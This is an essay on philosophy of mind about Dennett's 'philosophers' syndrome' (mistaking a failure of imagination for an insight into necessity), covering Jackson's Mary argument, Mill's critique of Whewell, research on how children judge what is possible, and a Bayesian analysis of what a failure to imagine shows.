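# Philosophers' syndrome: mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity

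## What Dennett named, and the case of Mary that prompted it

Philosophers' syndrome is the error of concluding that something is impossible because one cannot imagine it. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named it in his 1991 book *Consciousness Explained*. He defined it in the twelfth chapter, "Qualia Disqualified", as "mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity" (p. 401). He had just spent three pages on a thought experiment about colour, which he called a classic provoker of the syndrome.

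The definition is a single clause, so it helps to write out the reasoning it describes, with P standing for whatever the person is trying to imagine:

1. I cannot imagine P.
2. So P is impossible.
3. So not-P is necessary.

The mistake is to infer "P is impossible" from "I cannot imagine P". "I cannot imagine P" is a claim about the speaker, and its truth depends on things like what she has read, how long she tried and how much she can hold in her head at once. It may be false of her neighbour, and it may stop being true of her once somebody shows her a diagram. "P is impossible" is a claim about the world, and its truth doesn't depend on who is trying to imagine P. To get from one to the other, she needs the further premise that whatever she cannot imagine is impossible, which few people would accept if they saw it written down. The next step, from "P is impossible" to "not-P is necessary",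 is valid because both mean that P could not have been so.

Philosophers often defend a similar-sounding principle. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Imagination in the Western Tradition*, Amy Kind discusses the "imaginability principle", the claim that if we can imagine a scenario, it is in some sense possible. This doesn't imply that what we can't imagine is impossible. Even if everything imaginable is possible, there may be many possible things that no one can imagine.

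The word "impossible" also has several senses, some stronger than others, and people shift between them. A round square is logically impossible because its description contradicts itself. A signal faster than light is physically impossible, though the idea contains no contradiction. Reading every book in a national library is impossible for a person only because of practical limits. The dispute in the case that prompted Dennett's remark is about logical possibility, specifically whether any reasoner, however able, could derive one body of facts from another by thought alone.

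### Jackson's colour scientist

The case of Mary comes from a 1982 article by the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson. He argued against physicalism, the view that everything, including minds, is physical or fixed by physical facts. His argument appealed to qualia, the supposed private, felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks to the person seeing it.

In Jackson's thought experiment, Mary is a brilliant scientist who has to investigate the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television monitor. She specialises in the neurophysiology of vision and acquires all the physical information there is about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky and use words like "red" and "blue". She knows, for example, which wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina, and how the nervous system then makes the throat and lungs produce the sentence "The sky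 is blue". Jackson asks whether she will learn anything when she is let out or given a colour television, and says "it seems just obvious" that she will. Since she already had all the physical information, he concludes that there is more to know than that, and that physicalism is false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* entry reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

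1. Before her release, Mary has all the physical information about human colour vision.
2. There is some information about human colour vision that she does not have before her release.
3. Therefore not all information is physical information.

"Physical" has a very broad sense here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it covers the receptors and neurons, the whole network of causes that links light to behaviour, and even the results of psychological experiments, provided they can be stated without words for felt qualities. Mary therefore knows how any normal person will react to any colour, including what each nerve cell will do and every word the person will say. Dennett's reply depends on taking the full extent of her knowledge seriously.

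Jackson stipulates that Mary has all the physical information. His argument depends on the further claim that she still lacks something, which he supports in the famous passage by saying that it seems obvious. One of his predecessors, the English philosopher C. D. Broad, imagined in 1925 a mathematical archangel who could perceive the microscopic structure of atoms. The archangel would know exactly how ammonia is put together and could predict the changes it causes in the nose and the olfactory nerves. But Broad wrote that the archangel could not possibly know what ammonia smells like unless someone told him or he had smelled it himself.

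Most people side with Jackson. Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner (2022), in *Who knows what Mary knew*, put a version of the story to members of the general US population, and 82.1% reported the intuition that Mary does not know what seeing red is like until she sees it. The intuition appeared across demographic groups, so it is not confined to philosophers, though they do seem to share it. Dennett listed eight philosophers who imagined the case in the usual way, several of them physicalists, and could name only one, Paul Churchland, who had seriously resisted. Physicalists who grant that Mary learns something usually argue that this does not undermine physicalism, but Dennett refused to grant that she learns anything.

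### Knowing a lot and knowing everything

Dennett thought the story was a bad thought experiment because it encourages people to misunderstand its premises. He called it an intuition pump, his term for a thought experiment designed to draw out a particular intuitive judgement. An intuition pump can be good, but he complains in this chapter that such a story can give readers a gut feeling without giving them a reason for it.

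Dennett argues that readers do not follow the directions. Jackson asks them to imagine someone who has all the physical information about colour vision, which is so "preposterously immense", in Dennett's phrase, that nobody even tries. Instead, they imagine that Mary knows a great deal, perhaps everything that anyone knows today. A Mary who knew only that much would learn something on her release. Dennett agrees that she would in any realistic version of the story, but adds that in such a version she would not know everything physical.

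Dennett wrote a different ending to make the usual picture less compelling. Mary's captors try to trick her by making a bright blue banana the first coloured thing she sees. She protests that bananas are yellow and this one is blue. The captors are dumbfounded. Mary explains that she knows everything about the physical causes and effects of colour vision, so she had already written down exactly what impression a yellow or blue object would make on her nervous system. She therefore knew what thoughts she would have, and the blue did not surprise her. She adds that her listeners find this hard to imagine because anyone would find it hard to imagine the consequences of knowing everything physical about anything.

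The banana is a demanding test because, to catch the trick, Mary has to recognise blue the first time she sees it, without anyone naming it for her. In the usual picture, as Dennett noted, if her captors showed her two wooden blocks and told her only that one was red and the other blue, she would not know which was which.

Dennett argued that imagining that Mary knows a lot is no way to find out what follows from her having all the physical information, just as imagining that she is filthy rich is no way to find out what would follow from her owning everything. If she owned everything, she couldn't go shopping, because nobody else would have anything to sell her. Imagining her with more and more money would never reveal this, since a filthy rich woman can still shop.

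Dennett wrote that his ending does not prove that Mary learns nothing. He meant it to show that the usual ending does not prove that she learns something. In *Sweet Dreams* (2005), he described the two versions as "two little fantasies pulling in opposite directions", neither with any demonstrated authority. This draw is worse for Jackson than for Dennett, because Jackson needs Mary's ignorance as a premise, while Dennett needs only that nobody has established it. But the draw does not show that physicalism is true, and Dennett sometimes went further. In the same chapter he stated flatly that Mary "won't learn anything, and she won't be surprised", a claim that needs a separate argument.

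In 1991, Dennett sketched how Mary could work out in advance what seeing colours is like. She already knows black, white and the greys, the difference between a surface's colour and its gloss, and precisely what each colour will do to her nervous system. She only has to identify those effects "from the inside". If her brain has some telltale reaction that only yellow produces, she could tell that a new colour was not yellow. Dennett argued that if she can do even that much, she can work her way to complete advance knowledge, since she knows every such reaction and not just the telltale ones.

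Dennett illustrated the difference between the difficult and the impossible with the spies Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who improvised a password by tearing a Jell-O box in two. Each half identified its mate, because nobody could in practice copy so intricate an edge. Dennett then imagined an impostor who turns up with a matching piece he made himself. The Rosenbergs cry "Impossible!" and he answers that it was only difficult, and that he had all the information he needed. The Rosenbergs had mistaken the practical limits that protected their password for an impossibility in principle.

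This argument has a gap, because a defender of Jackson can accept that a reaction only blue produces would let Mary name the banana's colour once she saw it, and still say that she learned how blue looks at that moment. Howard Robinson pressed a version of this objection in 1993, distinguishing knowing what one would say and how one would react from knowing what the experience is like. Dennett replied that neither Robinson nor anyone else had spelled out and defended such a distinction, and that someone who knew everything about her own reactions might well know what the experience would be like. The reply shifts the burden of proof without discharging it. Dennett more or less said so in 1991, when he admitted, in the sentence that named the syndrome, that his sketch would not satisfy Mary's admirers and that the real proving would have to go on somewhere far from Jackson's example.

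Jackson later gave up the argument. According to Kind, in *Mary's Powers of Imagination*, his main reasons came from representationalism, roughly the view that how an experience feels depends on what it represents. Dennett therefore cannot take credit for Jackson's change of mind.

### Drawing a blank and picturing the wrong thing

Dennett's phrase "a failure of imagination" covers two different failures. A person may try to imagine something and come up with nothing, or she may vividly imagine something else instead. His account of Mary contains both. The premise is so vast that readers cannot even try to imagine an all-knowing scientist, so they imagine a well-informed one. The second failure is harder to notice. A person who comes up with nothing can usually tell, but readers who picture Mary gasping at her first red rose find the scene easy and convincing, and do not notice that they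 have imagined the wrong scientist.

The two mishaps can also work together. The reader pictures a Mary who is merely well informed, sees that she must be surprised, and then tries to imagine an unsurprised Mary and cannot. This failure looks like a discovery about Mary, but it comes from having substituted a well-informed Mary for one who knows every physical fact about color.

Kind has given the closest attention to what it is to imagine something wrongly, though she is interested in what Mary can imagine from inside the room, while Dennett is interested in what readers can imagine about Mary. She points out that people say "I can't imagine" for several reasons. Told of a school shooting, they may be expressing horror or declining to dwell on it. They may also mean that they would imagine it badly, but that would still be imagining it. Memory works differently, since someone who claims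 to remember feeling relieved, when in fact she felt disappointed, does not remember how she felt. On Kind's account, the imaginer's intention settles what an imagining is of, so people can imagine something inaccurately and still be imagining that thing. A mother who pictured her unborn baby with less hair than he turns out to have was still picturing him.

If Kind is right, a reader of Jackson who means to imagine the all-knowing Mary does imagine her, but gets her wrong. This counts against one way of putting Dennett's charge, that such readers imagine something other than what the premises require. The charge still holds in another form, because nobody should infer how an all-knowing scientist would behave from a picture that leaves out most of what she knows, whether or not it counts as a picture of the all-knowing Mary. But the readers' fault is that they imagined carelessly, rather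 than that they reached a limit to what they can imagine, and they might correct it by taking more care.

In *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, Dennett (1995) made the same complaint about another popular thought experiment, the zombie that behaves just like a person but has no conscious experience. He wrote that philosophers who say they can conceive of zombies underestimate the task and end up imagining something that "violates their own definition".

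### Incredulity

A better-known error, the argument from incredulity, is much like this one. Someone reasons that a claim is false because she cannot believe it or imagine how it could be true. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote of the "Argument from Personal Incredulity" in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), taking his examples from a book by Hugh Montefiore, the Bishop of Birmingham. Montefiore accepted evolution but doubted that natural selection could explain its course. Dawkins counted 35 examples in a single chapter, among them "I find it hard to understand" and "I cannot see how". In one, Montefiore reasoned that if polar bears dominate the Arctic, they would seem to have had no need of white camouflage. Dawkins answered that predators need to hide too, since a seal that sees the bear coming can escape. His larger point was that even if the foremost authority in the world could not explain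 something, it would not follow that the thing is inexplicable.

Dawkins also retold a story about the zoologists Donald Griffin and Robert Galambos, who told a conference in 1940 that bats find their way by echoes. One distinguished scientist was so incredulous that he seized Galambos by the shoulders and shook him. Dawkins observed that the mathematics of vision is just as hard, yet nobody has trouble believing that small animals can see. People find echolocation harder to believe because they can see but cannot echolocate.

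The starting point is the same in both errors, a fact about the speaker. They differ in where they end up. Montefiore concluded that natural selection had not, by itself, produced certain traits. That is a claim about what happened, and it leaves open that things might have gone otherwise. Someone with philosophers' syndrome concludes that a thing could not have been so under any circumstances. This much stronger conclusion is in one way easier to attack. To answer the bishop, Dawkins needed an explanation of white fur that was likely to be true. To answer a person who thinks logic rules something out, a single coherent story will do, however far-fetched, which is why Dennett could fight Jackson with a painted banana. (Whether the banana story really is coherent is, of course, what they disagree about.)

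In practice people drift from one error into the other. Montefiore's phrases include an unqualified "It is impossible". The phrase "impossible to believe" hides the drift, because "impossible" there applies to the believing. In an essay on philosophers and artificial intelligence, Dennett described a milder problem, a sense of silliness that inhibits philosophers as much as their insight into logical necessity does.

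In *Sweet Dreams*, Dennett returned to the difference between hard and impossible. The philosopher William Lycan had suggested that what someone knows when they know how blue looks is ineffable, or at least very hard to put into words. Dennett asked how many words it would take. A few dozen, he said, can tell someone who has never seen a triangle what to expect, and a good novelist can convey Paris by moonlight in a few thousand. He then asked why we should be so sure that a few billion could not convey red to a reader like Mary, who could take in a ten-billion-word treatise as easily as the rest of us take in a sentence. He insisted that Jackson's story is about impossibility, and that people's difficulty in imagining such a description is "negligible support" for so strong a claim.

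## When being unable to imagine something is evidence that it is impossible

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill complained of this error in the 1840s, before Dennett did. He found it in the work of William Whewell, a Cambridge scholar and historian of science. Whewell's test for a necessary truth was that we cannot conceive its reverse, "even by an effort of imagination". For example, nobody can imagine three and two making seven. He thought we could never learn such truths from experience, because we observe only what happens, not what must happen.

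### Habit and ignorance

Mill argued in *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive* that what we can conceive has very little bearing on what is possible, and depends instead on the history and habits of our own minds. If we have often met two things together and never apart, we find it harder and harder to think of them apart, and may eventually be unable to. It then seems inconceivable to us that they could exist separately in nature. Mill thought that educated people are less prone to this because they have met their ideas in more varied combinations, but that nobody is exempt.

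His evidence was cases in which learned people had rejected as impossible something that later generations easily conceived. Some of the best earlier thinkers could not believe in the antipodes, people living on the opposite side of the Earth, because they could not conceive of gravity pulling "upwards". Descartes's followers rejected Newton's theory that all bodies attract one another because they could not conceive of a body acting where it is not. They believed instead in invisible whirlpools of matter in the heavens, for which they had no evidence. Newton himself found action at a distance hard to conceive and supposed that some subtle ether must carry the attraction.

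Mill added that most scientists of his day had learned to conceive of the sun attracting the Earth with nothing in between, but still could not conceive of it lighting the Earth that way. In the early twentieth century, physicists gave up the ether that was supposed to carry light. This is Mill's best example, because he chose it before anyone knew how it would turn out. His Cartesian example is weaker now, because on Einstein's theory gravity does not act instantly across empty space. The Cartesians were therefore partly right about the physics, but they were still wrong to think they could settle the matter by what they could conceive.

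Mill then used Whewell as an example. The first law of motion, that a moving body keeps going in a straight line at the same speed unless something acts on it, had once seemed absurd, because everything people saw moving slowed down and stopped. It took generations to become familiar. Whewell knew this history well, but he wrote that we can now see that the law might have been known without any experience. He also wrote that we cannot conceive of a world in which chemical elements combine in anything but fixed proportions, though this had been established so recently that its discoverer was still alive. Whewell had even observed that once a scientific theory is accepted, people come to find the rejected view inconceivable as well as false. Mill said he needed nothing more to refute Whewell's theory.

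Patricia Churchland, an American philosopher who works closely with neuroscience, made a similar case in a dispute about whether science can explain consciousness. Churchland (1996), in *The Hornswoggle Problem*, started from a textbook fallacy, the argument from ignorance, which she set out roughly like this:

1. Science understands very little about P.
2. So we know that science can never explain P, or never explain it in terms of some particular kind of property.

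Nobody falls for the argument in this bare form, but Churchland thought people do when someone adds the premise "I cannot imagine how we could ever explain P". That premise only adds a psychological fact about the speaker, so the conclusion still doesn't follow. Her high school biology teacher defended vitalism, the belief that living things contain something beyond ordinary chemistry, by saying he could not imagine getting living things out of dead molecules. Aristotle likewise could not imagine how a complex organism could come from a fertilised egg, which Churchland called a fact about Aristotle and not about embryos.

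She also pointed out that saying "I can imagine it" requires very little. Suppose someone says he can imagine how the brain coordinates the senses with movement, but not how it produces consciousness. He can't be imagining the first in detail, because nobody knows the details. If all he has in mind is sensory neurons passing signals through other neurons to motor neurons, he could just as well imagine that those neurons produce consciousness. He finds only the first imaginable because he holds it to a lower standard.

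Scientists have also been bad at guessing which problems will be hard to solve. Before 1953, many biologists thought they would have to work out how proteins fold before they could learn how parents pass on traits. But the structure of DNA gave them the basic answer about inheritance first, and protein folding was still unsolved when Churchland wrote. Astronomers expected more data to resolve the small anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but it took Einstein to explain it. They also thought it would be very hard to find out what stars are made of, since nobody could fetch a sample, but then they learned to identify the elements from starlight.

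These examples count against treating a failure to imagine something as evidence that it is impossible in fields where people knew little. Churchland limited her conclusion in the same way, writing that if neuroscience had got as far with the brain as molecular biology has with heredity, "then of course we would be in a different position". This is a considerable concession, because if a failure to imagine something were only ever a fact about the speaker, it would make no difference how much the speaker knew.

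### The round square and the antipodes

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer held that the best test we have of any belief is whether we can conceive its negation. He defended this test against Mill in "Mill versus Hamilton – The Test of Truth", included in his *Essays*. Spencer distinguished unbelievable propositions, which we can frame in thought but can't accept because they clash so badly with our experience, from inconceivable ones, whose terms we can't bring together in thought at all. He also argued that Mill's learned men had misapplied the test by using it on complicated propositions without first breaking them into simple ones. Such mistakes don't show that the test is unreliable, just as mistakes in long sums don't show that arithmetic is.

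It is fair to reply to Mill that many of the things on his list were only unbelievable to the people who called them inconceivable. People who denied the antipodes, for example, could picture a man standing on the underside of a globe, but they objected that he would fall off. However, if the ablest people of an age can mistake the unbelievable for the inconceivable, then anyone who reports that something is inconceivable may be making the same mistake, and needs some way to check.

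The American lawyer and philosopher J. B. Stallo distinguished absolute from relative inconceivability in a series on the basic concepts of physics in *Popular Science Monthly* in 1873 and 1874. A thing is absolutely inconceivable if its description contradicts itself, and relatively inconceivable if it only conflicts with our other beliefs, which may be false.

A round square is absolutely inconceivable, and a short calculation shows why. Take a square whose sides are 2 units long. The middle of each side is 1 unit from the centre, and each corner is √2 (about 1.41) units from it. Every point on the edge of a round figure is the same distance from the centre, so a square could be round only if 1 equalled √2. No discovery about the world would change this, because the calculation uses only the meanings of "round" and "square" and ordinary plane geometry.

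The idea of people living at the antipodes conflicts with a separate belief, that heavy things everywhere fall in the same direction. Anyone who holds that belief will conclude that people on the far side of the Earth must drop into the sky. If they believe instead that things fall towards the centre of the Earth, the difficulty disappears. The people who denied the antipodes had found a real contradiction, but they should have given up their belief about falling instead.

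The calculation shows that a round square is impossible. Being unable to picture one doesn't show this, since nobody can clearly picture a polygon with a thousand sides either, and such polygons are possible. Someone who has only failed to imagine something therefore doesn't yet know whether it is impossible or just hard to imagine. To show that it is impossible, she has to derive a contradiction and check which assumptions she used.

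People can easily mistake being unable to imagine something for evidence that it is impossible, as Mill and Whewell's favourite example shows. Both thought nobody can conceive of two straight lines enclosing a space. Mathematicians later developed consistent geometries in which the straightest possible lines do meet twice, as two meridians on a globe meet at both poles. Two straight lines enclosing a space would contradict Euclid's axioms taken together, but other sets of axioms are also consistent.

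### Children who deny the possible

Mill drew his evidence from the history of science, but psychologists have found something similar in young children. In *Improbable or Impossible?* (2007), Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked 48 children aged 4 to 8, and 16 adults, whether various events could happen in real life. Some events were ordinary, like eating an apple. Some were impossible, like turning applesauce back into an apple or walking through a brick wall. Others were improbable but possible, like keeping a zebra as a pet or drinking onion juice.

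Children of every age agreed with the adults about the ordinary and the impossible events. The adults accepted the improbable events about as readily as the ordinary ones, but children aged 4 to 6 mostly said that the improbable events could not happen. The 8-year-olds accepted more of them than the younger children did, but far fewer than the adults.

In three further experiments, Shtulman and Carey varied the way they asked, but preschoolers still denied that improbable events could happen. Practice at telling the improbable from the impossible in one limited setting did not carry over to real life. Some children said that an improbable event would take magic, but more often they said that it could not happen. Preschoolers did better when they had to choose the possible event from a pair, one improbable and one impossible. They usually chose correctly, so they could tell the two apart.

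Shtulman and Carey concluded that young children judge whether an event is possible by trying to think of circumstances in which it would happen, and when they can't think of any, they take this as evidence that there are none. This is very close to philosophers' syndrome.

Later studies have made that conclusion harder to accept. *Denying the possible* (Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues, 2026) reviews nearly twenty years of this research and treats the 2007 explanation as one of several, none of which accounts for everything. If children deny an event because they cannot imagine how it would come about, then helping them imagine it should change their minds, but mostly it does not. In one study, children had more trouble picturing impossible events, like an onion turning into a banana, than improbable ones, like someone making onion juice, yet they often denied that either could happen.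 In another, 6- and 7-year-olds explained how a person might get a pet peacock (from a pet store, some said) and then overwhelmingly denied that anyone could have one. The children may have been thinking of how it would happen in a story, as the reviewers note, so this result is less decisive than it looks.

Children's judgements about bad behaviour raise a further difficulty. Many young children say that it is impossible to lie to a parent or to wear pyjamas to school. They have seen such things happen, and have often done them, so they are unlikely to say this because they cannot imagine the circumstances.

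Goulding and colleagues discuss three other explanations:

- Children may search their memories for something similar that has already happened, and call the event impossible if they find nothing.
- They may not fully separate what cannot happen from what should not. Adults show traces of this too, since they are more likely to call immoral acts impossible when they have to answer quickly.
- They may have a quick intuition that the event is impossible and fail to notice that they ought to doubt it.

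The explanation from memory has fairly good support. Children who first hear about someone with a pet elephant are more willing to accept a pet zebra. Explaining how a juicer works, with apples as the example, did not persuade children that anyone could drink cauliflower juice, but more children accepted it when the example was pickle juice. Bowman-Smith, Shtulman and Friedman, in *Distant Lands Make for Distant Possibilities*, found that the location of an event also matters. Canadian children between six and a half and eight judged improbable events possible 26% of the time when the events were set in Canada, and 49% of the time when they were set in a country very far away. The children's powers of imagination were presumably the same in both cases, but they may have thought that what they knew of home was a poor guide to somewhere else. Still, even the most effective prompts have not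 made children accept improbable events as readily as ordinary ones. Nor can a lack of precedents explain why a child denies that people can lie, since the child already knows of people lying.

The explanation based on memory resembles Mill's view. He asked how we could form a new conception "when experience affords no model on which to shape" it. He also noted that we can easily imagine the moon falling, though no one has seen it fall, because we have seen many other things fall. Adults may reason like this too. Most people accept that someone could live to 120 but not to 200, though few could name the biological mechanism that rules out 200. They know of people who lived a little past 100 but of nobody who came near 200.

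If the explanation from memory is right, people may sometimes give "I can't imagine it" as a reason for a verdict they had already reached by other means. That would make the syndrome harder to cure than Dennett's name for it suggests. Many of the children who managed to picture onion juice still called it impossible.

### How likely success would have been

Mill and Spencer can both be right about their own examples because failing to find something is sometimes good evidence that it isn't there. Someone who looks for her keys in a drawer and finds it empty has excellent evidence that they aren't in it, but if she glances round a dark warehouse and doesn't see them, she has almost no evidence that they aren't there. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) applied this idea to the argument from ignorance, the fallacy that Churchland had found in her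 biology teacher's reasoning. They argued that many arguments from ignorance are legitimate arguments about probability, and that the textbook examples are weak ones.

*The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) argues that an absence of evidence should change our confidence in a claim only if that absence is more likely when the claim is false than when it is true, or vice versa. Bertrand Russell's example was a china teapot orbiting the sun, too small to detect from Earth. We would fail to see it whether or not it existed, so not seeing it is no evidence either way. If a man asks his partner about an affair and she says nothing, her silence is evidence of the affair, because she would probably have denied it if it were false.

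The same rule applies to imagination. Let P be whatever someone has tried and failed to imagine. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

odds that P is possible, after failing = odds before × (chance of failing if P is possible ÷ chance of failing if P is impossible)

A person's failure to imagine P is evidence that P is impossible only to the extent that she would probably have succeeded if P were possible. The probabilities here measure how confident she should be, which can change as she thinks about a round square even though its impossibility does not.

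This example uses invented numbers. Suppose she starts out thinking it 50% likely that P is possible, and that nobody ever imagines something impossible. The table shows how confident she should be that P is possible after trying and failing to imagine it.

| If P were possible, her chance of imagining it | Her confidence that P is possible, after failing |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 1% |
| 90% | about 9% |
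| 50% | about 33% |
| 5% | about 49% |

In the second row, she had a 10% chance of failing if P was possible and was certain to fail if it was not. The odds that P is possible therefore drop from 1:1 to 1:10, a probability of about 9%. In the last row, she would almost certainly have failed either way, so she has learned almost nothing.

None of the figures in the table reaches zero, because her failure to imagine P would prove it impossible only if she were certain to succeed with anything possible. Otherwise she needs a contradiction, like the one in the round square, to prove it impossible. If she started with good independent grounds for thinking P 95% likely to be possible, and had a 90% chance of imagining it if it was, her failure would lower the probability that P is possible only to about 66%.

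The fact that many other people have also failed to imagine something adds less evidence than one might expect. If ten people tried independently, and each had a 5% chance of succeeding if the thing were possible, their combined failure would lower the probability that it is possible from 50% to about 37%. But people who have read the same books and formed the same habits tend to fail together, so ten failures may be little more evidence than one. For example, the many scholars who rejected the antipodes all had the same idea of "down".

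Mill and Whewell's dispute then depends largely on how likely a person is to succeed in imagining what is possible in a given field. Mill thought that imagination works very well for simple shapes. He said that our mental pictures of lines and angles resemble real ones so closely that we can experiment on them, and that we know this because we have so often compared the two. Children who see a bag with ten blue marbles and one red one readily agree that someone could draw the red one without looking. They can see every possible outcome, so they don't have to search for one. Aristotle's chance of imagining how an egg becomes an animal was close to zero, since he lacked microscopes, cell theory and about two thousand years of later research.

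People have to estimate their own chance of success, and those who know least about a subject may estimate it badly. Goulding and colleagues raise this as a problem for the idea that children would do better if they noticed their own uncertainty. A child who knows nothing about how an improbable event could happen may feel no uncertainty. Churchland's biology teacher didn't feel any either. He thought it obvious that chemistry could not explain life. To judge how strong a piece of evidence his failure to imagine such an explanation was, he would have needed to know a good deal of the chemistry he was missing.

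## Whether the charge holds against Mary and zombies

The philosophers Dennett accused do not think they are reasoning like Churchland's biology teacher. Defenders of the Mary argument say that its premise concerns what follows from the physical facts, regardless of how much of that anyone can picture. Defenders of the zombie argument can say that they have succeeded in imagining something, so they have no failure of imagination to mistake for an insight into necessity.

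### Deducing what red looks like

In *Sweet Dreams*, Dennett wrote that Mary had deduced what red would look like "in a 4765-step proof", and green in only another 300 steps. He admitted that he had made this up, and asked an imagined opponent which established fact or principle it contradicted. The opponent could only reply that obviously nobody can deduce what a colour looks like without having seen one. Dennett traced this conviction to Locke and Hume, and thought the whole Mary argument depended on it.

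The American philosopher Torin Alter, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience*, replied that Dennett had run together two claims:

- Non-deducibility: some truths about experience cannot be deduced a priori (by reasoning alone) from the complete physical truth.
- The experience requirement: nobody can know what it is like to see colours without having seen them.

Jackson's argument needs only non-deducibility, the claim that Mary cannot work out what red is like from her lectures. It does not need the experience requirement, the claim that she can learn this only by seeing red, which Alter himself thinks is false. In 1966 Peter Unger imagined scientists building a man who matches, cell for cell, somebody who has seen red. The copy would presumably know what red looks like although he has never seen it. But he would not have worked it out from physics, so the case does not count against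 non-deducibility.

Alter also allows that people can deduce some truths about experience. Someone who has seen red, white and blue separately might work out from a description what it is like to see an American flag. But this deduction relies on knowing how the three colours look, and Mary has no comparable knowledge.

Dennett's fullest account of how Mary might work out what seeing colour is like is a story about a robot called RoboMary. She is a Mark 19, a type of robot that normally sees in colour, but she has black-and-white cameras. She learns the code that Mark 19s use for a million shades and writes software to colour in her camera images. When she looks at a ripe banana, the software looks up the usual colour of ripe bananas and inserts it in the right pixels. She compares her results with those of other Mark 19s looking at the same objects and corrects any errors. When she gets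 colour cameras, she notices no difference.

Many readers will think she cheated by giving herself colour experiences early. Dennett therefore told a harder version:

1. He locks RoboMary's colour system. Software that she cannot alter removes every value except the greys, so she can neither see a colour nor imagine one.
2. She looks at a ripe tomato, which appears grey, and records everything that this does to her, down to thousands of temporary settings in her cognitive machinery. Her total response is state A.
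3. She builds a complete model of herself in spare memory, without the lock, and finds out how it would respond to a red tomato. The model goes into state B, the state she would have been in if her colour system had been working.
4. She notes every difference between A and B and adjusts herself until she is in B.
5. When somebody unlocks her colour system and gives her colour cameras, nothing surprises her.

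State B is the state that seeing red normally leaves behind, not an experience of red or even an act of imagining it. Most sighted people are in a similar state when they are looking at something else, and they still know what red looks like. Dennett concluded that RoboMary knows it too. He answered that the objection that robots have no colour experiences assumes physicalism is false, since on his version people are also robots, "made of robots made of robots".

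Alter objects that RoboMary's fourth step is not deduction. He compares two ways of learning that the angles of a trapezoid add up to 360 degrees. In one, you construct a proof from Euclid's axioms. In the other, a neuroscientist from the future gives you a device that puts your brain into the state of someone who knows the answer, but it works only if you first think about the axioms for a few seconds. You use the axioms both times, but only the proof shows that the answer follows from them. RoboMary likewise uses her physical knowledge to build the right state in herself.

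RoboMary does deduce a description of state B before she enters it. But Alter argues that Mary could read the same description and be as puzzled about B as she is about seeing red. For all she could tell, B might preserve the look that other people get from grass. He presents Dennett with a dilemma: either the state contains the information about how red looks, and RoboMary has helped herself to that information, or it doesn't, and it is hard to see how being in it would help her.

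Dennett replied to an earlier form of the objection by saying that it rests on an "improbable and extravagant distinction" between deduction and other kinds of "knowledgeable self-enlightenment". The trapezoid example makes the distinction look quite ordinary. Howard Robinson's *From the Knowledge Argument to Mental Substance* (2016) makes much the same complaint as Alter, and Robinson's earlier exchange with Dennett also concerned what Mary could know in advance.

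Dennett would do better to say that once Mary has the full description of B, there is no further fact about red to puzzle her. That is a claim about what experience is, and the robot story doesn't establish it. In *What RoboDennett still doesn't know*, Beaton (2005) similarly argues that Dennett's reasoning depends on a larger thesis, that there is "no fact of the matter" about the nature of subjective experience.

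Alter is right about what the premise claims, but people may still believe it for the reason Dennett gave. Defending the premise against RoboMary, Alter says it remains "intuitively plausible" that Mary cannot make the deduction. Dennett found a purer example in an article by George Graham and Terry Horgan. They considered a Mary who accepts Michael Tye's physicalist theory of experience, and argued carefully that, if the theory were true, she would have no reason to expect any surprise on her release. Then they wrote, "Surely, we submit, she should be both surprised and delighted", and concluded that the theory leaves something out. Dennett accepted everything up to "surely" and concluded that she would not be surprised.

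### Physicalists who disagree with Dennett

Churchland also rejected the Mary argument, but she did not predict that Mary would know what to expect. She wrote that Mary's brain needs certain wiring and certain patterns of activity for Mary to experience green, and that reading about activity in V4, one of the brain's visual areas, will not produce any there. She concluded that we can learn nothing from Mary's case about whether science can explain qualia.

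Defenders of the argument can agree that reading gives nobody an experience of green, but they claim that Mary also lacks a piece of knowledge. Churchland's answer therefore works only if Mary lacks the experience, and perhaps something that comes with it, but not knowledge of a fact. Some physicalists defend such a view, holding that to know what red is like is to be able to imagine, recognise and remember it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* reports Brian Loar's objection that people can reason with this knowledge as they do with facts, for example by inferring that if seeing red is like this, it is not like that.

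Jackson had changed sides by the late 1990s. In 1982 he had held that qualia are real but have no effects on the physical world. Jackson, in *Postscript on Qualia*, asked where our knowledge of experience comes from. Seeing red leaves a memory trace, which is why people know what it is like when nothing red is in sight, and purely physical causes produce the trace. He then applied a rough maxim, that we should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. A full explanation of how Mary comes by her new opinion about red will mention only physical causes. She therefore has no good reason to think that she has discovered anything non-physical. (Someone who believes that a non-physical mind acts on the brain would reject this, but Jackson took that view to be false.)

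Jackson also needed to explain why it seems so obvious that Mary learns something. Information about how things are related usually takes work to collect. To find out whether the weather in Chicago is typical for the time of year, for instance, a visitor has to compare it with many other days. Jackson suggested that sensory experience almost instantly gives us complex information about what is happening inside us, so we mistake it for information about some simple inner quality. Physics describes no such quality, so we suppose it must be something extra.

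In *Mind and Illusion*, Jackson wrote that he had "capitulated" to the majority who side with science when it conflicts with intuition. He filled out his diagnosis with representationalism. An experience represents a tomato as red, and we mistake the redness it represents for a property of the experience itself.

He still argued, however, that if physicalism is true, the nature of colour experience must follow a priori from the physical facts. It might follow as the universe's centre of gravity follows from the mass and position of everything in it, although nobody could do the calculation. Jackson came to agree with Dennett that what seeing red is like can in principle be deduced, but neither of them produced the deduction.

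Dennett thought that readers feel sure Mary would learn something because they imagine too little of what she knows, which they could correct by imagining more. Jackson thought that experience itself misleads us. If he was right, people could think very carefully about how much Mary knows and still feel sure that she would learn something.

### Imagining zombies

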